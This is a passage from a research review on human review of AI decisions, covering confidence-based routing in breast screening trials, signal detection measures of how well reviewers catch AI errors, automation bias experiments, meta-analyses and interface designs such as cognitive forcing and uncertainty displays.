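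Queues also make a fixed penalty c for passing on a case unrealistic, because one more case is a small burden when reviewers are idle and a large one when fifty cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* makes the penalty depend on how busy the reviewers are, and has the system keep learning while in use. But the feedback arrives late and only for cases that the system passed on, so it doesn't show how a person would have done on the cases the system kept. Random audits of those cases can provide some of the missing data.

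Agarwal and colleagues also object that reviewers change their behaviour when the routing or the advice changes. Records of their participants working without advice would have predicted 61% accuracy on the statements that the model rated likely false. When participants saw a signal that those statements were probably false, they were right 73% of the time. A system trained on reviewers' past answers could misjudge their accuracy in the same way if they gave those answers without the system.

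### One reader or two in breast screening

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial, the largest trial of routing in medicine, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to double reading or to a procedure in which one or two radiologists read the mammogram, depending on an AI score.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and its makers had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations should get each score. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, which turned out to be 7.2% of the total. The 0.7% of examinations that the software failed to score got the standard double reading.

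The radiologists could see the score from the start. The researchers wanted low scores to lead them to recall fewer healthy women for further tests, and high scores to make them more alert. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images before switching the marks on. The software flagged women with scores above 9.8 as extra high risk, and the radiologists were supposed to recall them unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they weren't deferring to the flag.

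*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
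| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure would lead to at most 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The procedure therefore met its target, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. There is much stronger evidence that it finds more cancers at screening, with 44% fewer readings.

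An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women shows why the second reading could be skipped so often. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues found that 208 of the 244 cancers detected with AI support were among the 2,875 women with a score of 10. Only six were among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, so radiologists read about 5,000 of those examinations for each cancer they found. These counts include only cancers that a reader found, so they leave out any that both the software and the reader missed.

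It is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from the routing, because radiologists in the AI group could also see the AI's scores and marks, while those in the comparison group could not. The scores and marks probably led to the 76 extra cancers being found, since removing the second reader from most examinations could hardly have done so. The routing accounts for the saved work. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* lists other limits, including that the trial covered one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

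A Spanish trial went further and removed radiologists from low-risk examinations. It applied two strategies in parallel to the mammograms of 31,301 women, according to a summary published by the French Institut national du cancer. In standard reading, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI strategy, the AI cleared the examinations it scored as low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports 252 cancers in all, with 54 found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by standard reading, so the AI strategy found 228 and standard reading found 198. The AI strategy also recalled more women, 5.5% compared with 4.8%, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

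### Where routing by confidence fails

Of the 24 cancers that the Spanish AI strategy missed, 11 had a low-risk score, so no radiologist looked at them under that strategy. Routing by confidence cannot catch confident errors like these, because it sends only uncertain cases to people. If a perfectly calibrated system settles 10,000 cases alone at a probability of 0.99, about 100 of the answers will still be wrong, and extra reviewers for the uncertain cases will not see any of them. A programme might reasonably accept these misses, because the strategy as a whole still found more cancers than standard reading did.

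A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a mammography system, the older of which was used in MASAI. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. This may be partly because many interval cancers were not visible yet. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which only 20 to 30% of them had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram.

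Unfamiliar inputs cause a different problem, because a system is calibrated only for a particular mix of cases. Suppose its answers with a probability of 0.9 are right 95% of the time for a group that makes up four-fifths of cases, and 70% of the time for everyone else. The average is 90%, so the system passes an overall calibration check. A reviewer who is right 80% of the time would be more accurate than the system on the smaller group, but the rule will not send those cases to a person. An organisation can find such a gap only if it records who belongs to which group. MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, so it could not check for such differences.

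Drift can also break the calibration, so the system may keep giving high probabilities while its accuracy falls. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate as conditions slowly shift. But this requires recent cases with known answers, and there may be none for a while after a sudden change. A separate check can help by sending any case that looks unlike the training data to a person, whatever its score.

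In some marginal cases, people disagree about the standard itself. This happened even with Wikipedia facts. The researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand and judged that 12 were due to a wrong or ambiguous label in the database and 8 were real mistakes. The statements they tested were politically neutral, so labels would probably cause more trouble in, for example, a content moderation queue.

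Suppose trained moderators split evenly over whether a certain kind of joke counts as harassment, and the "correct" label for each joke is one moderator's decision. A well-calibrated system will give these jokes a probability of 0.5. Another moderator will also match the label only half the time, so V(0.5) is 0.5 and, under the rule, there is no advantage in asking a person. If all the labels came instead from moderators who shared one view, the system could be highly confident about a question that divides the public, and no person would review the joke. An organisation may still want a person to decide such cases, but it would need a reason other than accuracy, such as who has the authority to interpret the harassment policy.

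## How often reviewers catch the system's errors

Human review improves the result only if the reviewer can tell the system's wrong outputs from its correct ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this task as signal detection, where the signal is a wrong output.

An organisation needs two rates to judge how well a reviewer performs. The hit rate, H, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false-override rate, F, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Both are needed because a reviewer who reversed every yes-or-no answer would correct all the system's errors but also make all its correct answers wrong.

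### When review reduces errors

Suppose a system gets a share p of its outputs wrong and a reviewer checks all of them. As a share of all outputs, the reviewer removes pH errors and adds (1 − p)F new ones. The error rate after review is therefore

p − pH + (1 − p)F.

This is lower than p, the error rate without review, only if

pH > (1 − p)F.

It is hard for a reviewer to reduce the total number of errors when the system is rarely wrong, because there are few errors to fix and many correct outputs to spoil. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs will fix 30 errors but introduce about 48, raising the total from 50 to about 68. Even a reviewer who corrected all 50 errors would still leave about 48 new ones if they wrongly overrode correct outputs at the same rate.

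If the system is worse and gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 120 errors and spoils 40 correct outputs, which reduces the total from 200 to 120. This reviewer breaks even when the system's error rate is about 7.7%, and below that rate introduces more errors than they fix. Switching to a better model could therefore turn a useful review into a harmful one, even though the reviewer is as skilled as before. Routing by confidence makes it easier to stay above the break-even rate, because it sends the reviewer cases that the system often gets wrong.

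The condition treats all errors as equally bad. If leaving an error in place does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as making a correct output wrong, the reviewer in the first example is worth having, even though the number of errors goes up. This could easily be the case at a hospital that worries mainly about missed bleeds.

### Skill and readiness to override

A reviewer may have a low false-override rate because they are good at recognising correct outputs, or only because they hardly ever override anything. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It assumes that each output strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, that wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, and that the reviewer overrides whenever the suspicion passes some threshold. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted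 work:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. The reviewer's sensitivity, d′, measures how different wrong and correct outputs look to them. If it is zero, they can't tell the two apart. Their response bias, c, is positive if they are reluctant to override the system and negative if they are quick to do so. The reviewer in the example has a d′ of 1.9 and a c of 0.7.

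The example reviewer is already somewhat reluctant to override, but could leave fewer errors by overriding even less. If all errors are equally bad and p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the best policy is to override only when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/p times as probable for a wrong output as for a correct one. When 5% of outputs are wrong, that threshold is 19 times, but this reviewer overrides at about 3.7 times. With the same sensitivity and the stricter threshold, they would catch only 27% of the errors but spoil very few correct outputs.

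| Reviewer of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong | H | F | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The example reviewer | 60% | 5% | 30 | 48 | 68 |
| Same sensitivity, best threshold | 27% | 0.6% | 14 | 6 | 42 |
| Catches nearly every error | 95% | 5% | 48 | 48 | 50 |

The best threshold also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If leaving an error in place is ten times as bad as spoiling a correct output, the required ratio drops from 19 to 1.9, and the reviewer in the example should override more often.

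The reviewers in the first and last rows leave the same number of errors, although one does nothing and the other finds almost every mistake. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers usually report only accuracy and how often people agree with the AI, and that these measures do not show where a person's threshold lies.

The threshold can also shift with the mix of cases. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports a face-matching experiment in which participants showed a response bias when mismatched pairs were less common. A hit rate measured in a laboratory may therefore not apply in a workplace. In most of the experiments below, the AI was wrong in a third to a half of cases, or in all of them, whereas a system in routine use may be wrong in one case out of twenty.

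### Errors that reviewers let through

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a medical AI starts to fail. They recruited 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation, but they had set its answers by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten.

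Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. The second arrangement is a form of cognitive forcing, which means making reviewers think a case through for themselves.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so 58% is also the hit rate. The hit rate was 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first and 52% for those who judged first, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The initial answers of those who judged first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they had not become worse at hearing murmurs. On balance, they changed correct answers to match the AI's wrong ones.

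On the first ten recordings, participants showed the other kind of failure, rejecting correct answers. The AI was right on nine, and participants were right on about eight on average. Whether or not they caught its one error, they must have rejected between one and two of its nine correct answers on average. With a system this accurate, even a reviewer who catches every error has to wrongly override fewer than about 11% of the correct answers to outperform the AI alone, and these participants probably exceeded that rate.

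Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed. Participants who judged first began to lose confidence in their own initial answers before they began to lose trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the system.

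The experiment has several limitations. Participants heard a recording but could not examine a patient. In the last ten trials, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was broken, so the effect of the mismatched pictures can't be separated from the effect of the wrong answers. Twenty-two participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results.

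Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful supervision: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The break-even condition covers only the first standard. Their participants, working with the AI, did no better than the AI alone while it was reliable, and did worse than people alone once it became unreliable.

Specialists can be misled in the same way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell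 from 82% to 46%.

Training in AI use does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

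The physicians given error-free advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73%. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so if the flawed advice lowered scores only in the other three, the loss in those cases was about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

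*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reviews similar evidence, including a randomised study in which a systematically biased AI lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. It also cites a later review of 1,469 patient visits at 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, which found that an AI assistant had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them. Clinicians kept the harmful recommendation out of the patient's final record in 48 of those visits (about 42%) and let it through in the other 67.

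Those errors may rarely have caused lasting harm. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and its investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the assistant. A reviewer's hit rate shows how many wrong outputs get past the reviewer, but not how many patients those outputs harm.

### Whether it matters that the advice comes from an AI

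People followed bad advice in all these studies, but they might have followed it just as readily from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm. A checklist stated which of the five answers were correct. In one version, four answers were correct, so a fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so a fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient.

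Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less fully when they thought an algorithm, rather than a colleague, had suggested them. Their final marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair mark when they thought the suggestion came from an algorithm, and 1.4 points when they thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.3 points, or 22% of the distance for suggestions attributed to a colleague. When the suggested mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

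However, the label explains only a small part of the error. The suggested mark was 3 points from the fair mark, and teachers who believed it came from a colleague still ended up 1.4 to 1.9 points off, even though they had the answer key. Much of what looks like deference to AI may be anchoring, which any suggested number can cause.

The extra deference to the algorithm was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who felt confident with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but they give employers no reason to assume that the staff most confident with technology will make the best reviewers.

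Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let the harsh mark stand because they saw the algorithm as competent and accountable. This explanation is weak because teachers answered the questions about competence only after they had graded, and on average they rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague in both versions. The experiment used only wrong marks, so it shows how far teachers correct errors but not how often they would wrongly change a correct mark.

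### Overrides that do not track errors

Some reviewers override often without protecting anyone, because they override good and bad outputs alike. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an example in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs. In 2021 they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to use short profiles to predict how other people had done in a mathematics test. Participants could take an estimate from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers had matched the two estimates almost exactly.

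Some participants had to accept the estimate, while others could adjust it. Being allowed to adjust made people more willing to choose the algorithm and more confident in their predictions, but the adjustments made the predictions less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant for the algorithm's estimates alone. Participants were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and they changed the worst estimates by less when they did adjust them. Supervisors are supposed to correct large errors more often and by more, since these usually do the most damage. However, the students had only a short profile to go on and probably had little way to tell which estimates were far off.

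Unfair recommendations are harder for reviewers to catch, because a recommendation can be statistically accurate and still discriminate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission's research centre in 2023, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a set of sums or taken part in a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed.

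A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, as professionals were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this bias, while the generic one turned it into a bias against women and also led to discrimination against Italians. But the professionals did not follow the AI blindly. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance.

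Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice even when following it would benefit them. Most participants would have earned more by always following either AI's recommendations. In signal detection terms, they were quite willing to override the AI but had almost no sensitivity to whether its advice was fair. An auditor who saw only their high override rate might well mistake it for effective supervision.

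Participants were paid for picking good performers and not for treating applicants equally, which may explain part of the result. But the same conflict exists in real companies. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. The experiment is good evidence that a company cannot count on its reviewers to remove discrimination if it has neither told them how nor given them a reason to.

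Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the radiologists mentioned earlier, who gave an AI too little weight, did no better on average with its predictions than without them. Information about the patient's background did help them. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. Both come largely from the same image, so one unclear scan can mislead both the radiologist and the AI.

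### What the meta-analyses found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known meta-analysis on this subject, pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, which makes tasks with different scoring comparable. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

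The average combines two opposite results, a split that *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) treats as the central finding. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). The break-even condition predicts this pattern. A more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil, so they need to be better at telling the two apart to avoid making results worse.

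Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents found the studies, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The findings were broadly similar. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 results that also measured the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35).

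The two analyses share almost no studies, so their agreement is more convincing. But results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Many of the tasks also involved writing or other creative work rather than checking decisions. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, 30 papers at each stage.

The same seems to be true in health care. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which AI generally helped clinicians, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

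In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the average is too pessimistic because of how researchers design their experiments. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical participant did about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and without learning the right answers. Such a participant cannot learn when the AI tends to be wrong, which a radiologist might pick up over months of work.

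Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. Humans and AI working together did somewhat better in these conditions, though the evidence was tentative. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), but the uncertainty range included no benefit. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the result.

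Feedback does not always help reviewers catch errors, either. DHInsights reports experiments by Aranzazu Viñas, a psychologist at the University of the Basque Country, and her colleagues, in which physicians treated fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as more or less sensitive to a medicine. The physicians saw how each patient fared but still judged the medicine according to the false classification, even when the medicine had no effect on anyone. They did no better than lay people in an earlier study.

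The objection is still fair, because the people in these meta-analyses were mostly new to the task and to the AI. The results don't show how well an experienced reviewer with regular feedback could do. But many real reviewers get no such feedback. For example, a hiring manager rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to study how reviewers handled real cases with wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a hotline in Allegheny County, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that the authorities would later remove a child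 from home, it marked the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

The fault caused the tool to read some records as zero, so it displayed incorrect scores. Most were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done in 11,802 cases up to the end of 2017.

Staff paid attention to the tool, since their decisions matched its scores more closely after its introduction. But they did not rely on it alone. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and only about 30% of the others. They were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

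The investigations' outcomes support these choices. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same score band. Opening a case is also a human judgement, so this does not prove the staff were right, but it suggests they had picked out families in greater need.

Staff were less successful when the displayed score was too high. They declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory by mistake, only modestly more than the 34% they declined among all cases marked as mandatory. The 34% is not a rate of wrong overrides, because the score was never meant to settle the decision. A worker might decline to investigate a family with a correctly calculated high score because of something the caller had said.

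These staff may have done better than the participants in most experiments because they had heard the call, which the tool had not taken into account, and could read the correct entries in the same public records. The Moscow radiologists, whose reports were right wherever the software was wrong, could also read the original scan. Checking the evidence would help less when an AI misreads a faint heart murmur, because the murmur is also hard for a physician to hear.

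Access to the evidence can't be the whole explanation, since the Greek teachers had a complete answer key and still left much of the error uncorrected. But the teachers were marking one invented exercise in an online survey, while the hotline staff made decisions about real children every day. The staff also had the authority to disagree with the system, though they had to ask a supervisor in the mandatory cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary any of these conditions, so they cannot say which mattered.

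De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasize that the staff had learned to read the records and judge calls before the tool existed. They ask whether people hired after its introduction, who have always worked with a score, would catch as many of its mistakes.

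## Conditions that help or hinder a reviewer

The Allegheny study could not separate the effects of the conditions that may have helped the hotline staff, but experimenters have varied some conditions of review one at a time. Many of the measures they tested make people less willing to accept an AI's output, whether it is right or wrong, but few make people better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

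### Cognitive forcing

People seldom think through every recommendation. They tend to form a rule of thumb about when to trust the system and apply that instead. Cognitive forcing interrupts this habit, for example by asking for the reviewer's answer before showing the system's, or by making the reviewer wait.

Cognitive forcing designs are meant to make people think about AI advice rather than accept it automatically. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known trial in which they helped. The 199 participants worked with one of three forcing designs, with one of two simpler displays of AI advice and explanations, or without AI. People who used the forcing designs followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the simpler displays. On average, the designs helped people more if they had a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy mental effort.

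But the forcing designs also made people rely less on correct advice, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Whether forcing reduces errors overall therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose it raises the share of wrong outputs a reviewer corrects from 40% to 55%, and the share of correct outputs they wrongly override from 5% to 10%. Their ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones is almost unchanged. If 400 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the total number of errors after review falls from 270 to 240. If only 50 are wrong, it rises from about 78 to 118. Experiments with many planted errors can therefore make forcing look more useful than it would be with an accurate system. Forcing makes most sense for the uncertain cases that a routing rule picks out.

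Other trials found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a trial on psychiatric violence risk (n = 373) in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In the heart-sound experiment, participants who judged first caught fewer errors than those who saw the AI's answer first.

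Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither. Participants who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who answered what-if questions, although participants found the what-if questions more helpful. Neither exercise reliably outperformed having no exercise, and after adjustment for the task and the participant, looking for assumptions was associated with lower accuracy than having no exercise. The trial therefore supports choosing the assumptions exercise over the what-if questions more strongly than it supports adding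 either one.

### Explanations

People often treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, instead of using the explanation to check its reasoning for flaws. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Clickable sources, by contrast, encouraged people to accept correct suggestions and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones.

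Whether an explanation helps a reviewer depends partly on how much effort checking takes. A reviewer can accept the AI's answer, check it using its explanation, or do the task from scratch. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, a busy reviewer gains little from the explanation and may just accept the answer. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than solving the task alone.

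A box around a suspected bleed passes this test because the radiologist can look inside it. A fluent paragraph arguing for a diagnosis may not, because checking it can require much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. But even visual explanations don't always help. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that in the study of 457 clinicians who worked with a biased AI, image-based explanations did not significantly protect them from its wrong advice.

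The explanation may also misdescribe how the system reached its prediction. Many tools compute their explanations afterward, as an approximation of what the model did. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a small change in the input can alter such an explanation, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction. A reviewer may then be persuaded by reasons that played no part in the prediction.

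### Displays of uncertainty

A system can also show the reviewer how uncertain its answer is. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites another study in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept incorrect answers, although the effect depended on the phrasing.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment with 400 people that compared three approaches: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Participants solved logic problems from a law school entrance test and estimated quantities from images. Each approach reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but participants generally got no better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions they became more confident after relying on the AI when they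 should not have, or ignoring it when it was right.

In signal detection terms, the displays mostly shifted people's threshold for overriding and had little effect on their sensitivity. They could still help a hospital that worries mainly about accepted errors, since it may want a lower threshold. The display can be simple, as the three-level signal that Agarwal and colleagues tested worked as well as exact probabilities.

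### Withholding doubtful advice

If the system can identify which of its predictions are likely to be wrong, it could hide them from the reviewer. Designers usually estimate the benefit by simulation, assuming that a reviewer who gets no advice will decide as they would without the AI.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of each cause. One group of clinicians saw every score. For the second group, the researchers hid all the wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model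 defers to you".

The table covers only the scores selected for hiding, about nine in ten of which were wrong.

| Treatment decisions | No AI | Scores shown | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the scores removed almost all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Clinicians may have taken a missing pneumonia score to mean that the patient didn't have pneumonia, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The scores still shown may also have drawn their attention to the other causes. Jabbour and colleagues mention an earlier wildlife study in which the AI showed either all of its output or none, and there withholding the output did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. Sending a whole case to a person without any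 AI output may therefore be safer than showing part of the output.

Withholding advice can also affect how people treat the advice they do get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. For about half of the participants, the AI gave no advice on two of the middle decisions. Everyone got sound advice on the last two. Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skill highest, acceptance of that advice was 53% if the AI had sometimes withheld advice and 38% if it had always advised. Among the rest, acceptance was 68% and 73% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

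The self-rated experts may have tired of reconciling constant advice with their own views. But on two middle decisions, the AI recommended an alternative even to people in the comparison group who had already chosen well, which could have annoyed them. Since the advice was always sound, the experiment can't show whether the experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

### Evidence the AI did not supply

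A reviewer can catch an error more easily with evidence that doesn't contain the same error. The hotline staff had the caller's account, and a radiologist may have last year's scan. The support for this comes mostly from observing such workplaces. Trials suggest two ways in which having such evidence can fail to help.

One problem is that reviewers stop looking. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined the same 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample was small and the researchers had included an unusually high number of AI errors, so the size of the drop may not apply to ordinary screening.

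People also mistake repeated evidence for new evidence. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, asked 372 Danish primary care doctors to diagnose written cases of possible urinary tract infection. The doctors then saw a further result, labelled either as an AI prediction or as a dipstick test, a familiar urine test. The two were equally accurate, but doctors changed their estimates 41% less for the AI, and about a third largely ignored it. Yet when doctors who used the AI also saw a second signal that added no new information, they counted it as further support. A reviewer who checks a risk score against the records that produced it could make the same mistake.

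### Training

Training might teach reviewers where a system fails, but there is little good evidence on how much it helps. Every physician in the Pakistan trial had taken the course on evaluating AI output, and the planted errors still did damage, though the course may have reduced it.

In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who had used decision-support tools before coped better with hidden scores. Their rate of missed treatments was 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher for clinicians new to such tools. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so practice with such tools, medical training or both may have helped them.

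### Time and caseload

The time available for each case follows from a simple calculation:

minutes per case = 60 × reviewers × hours of review each ÷ cases.

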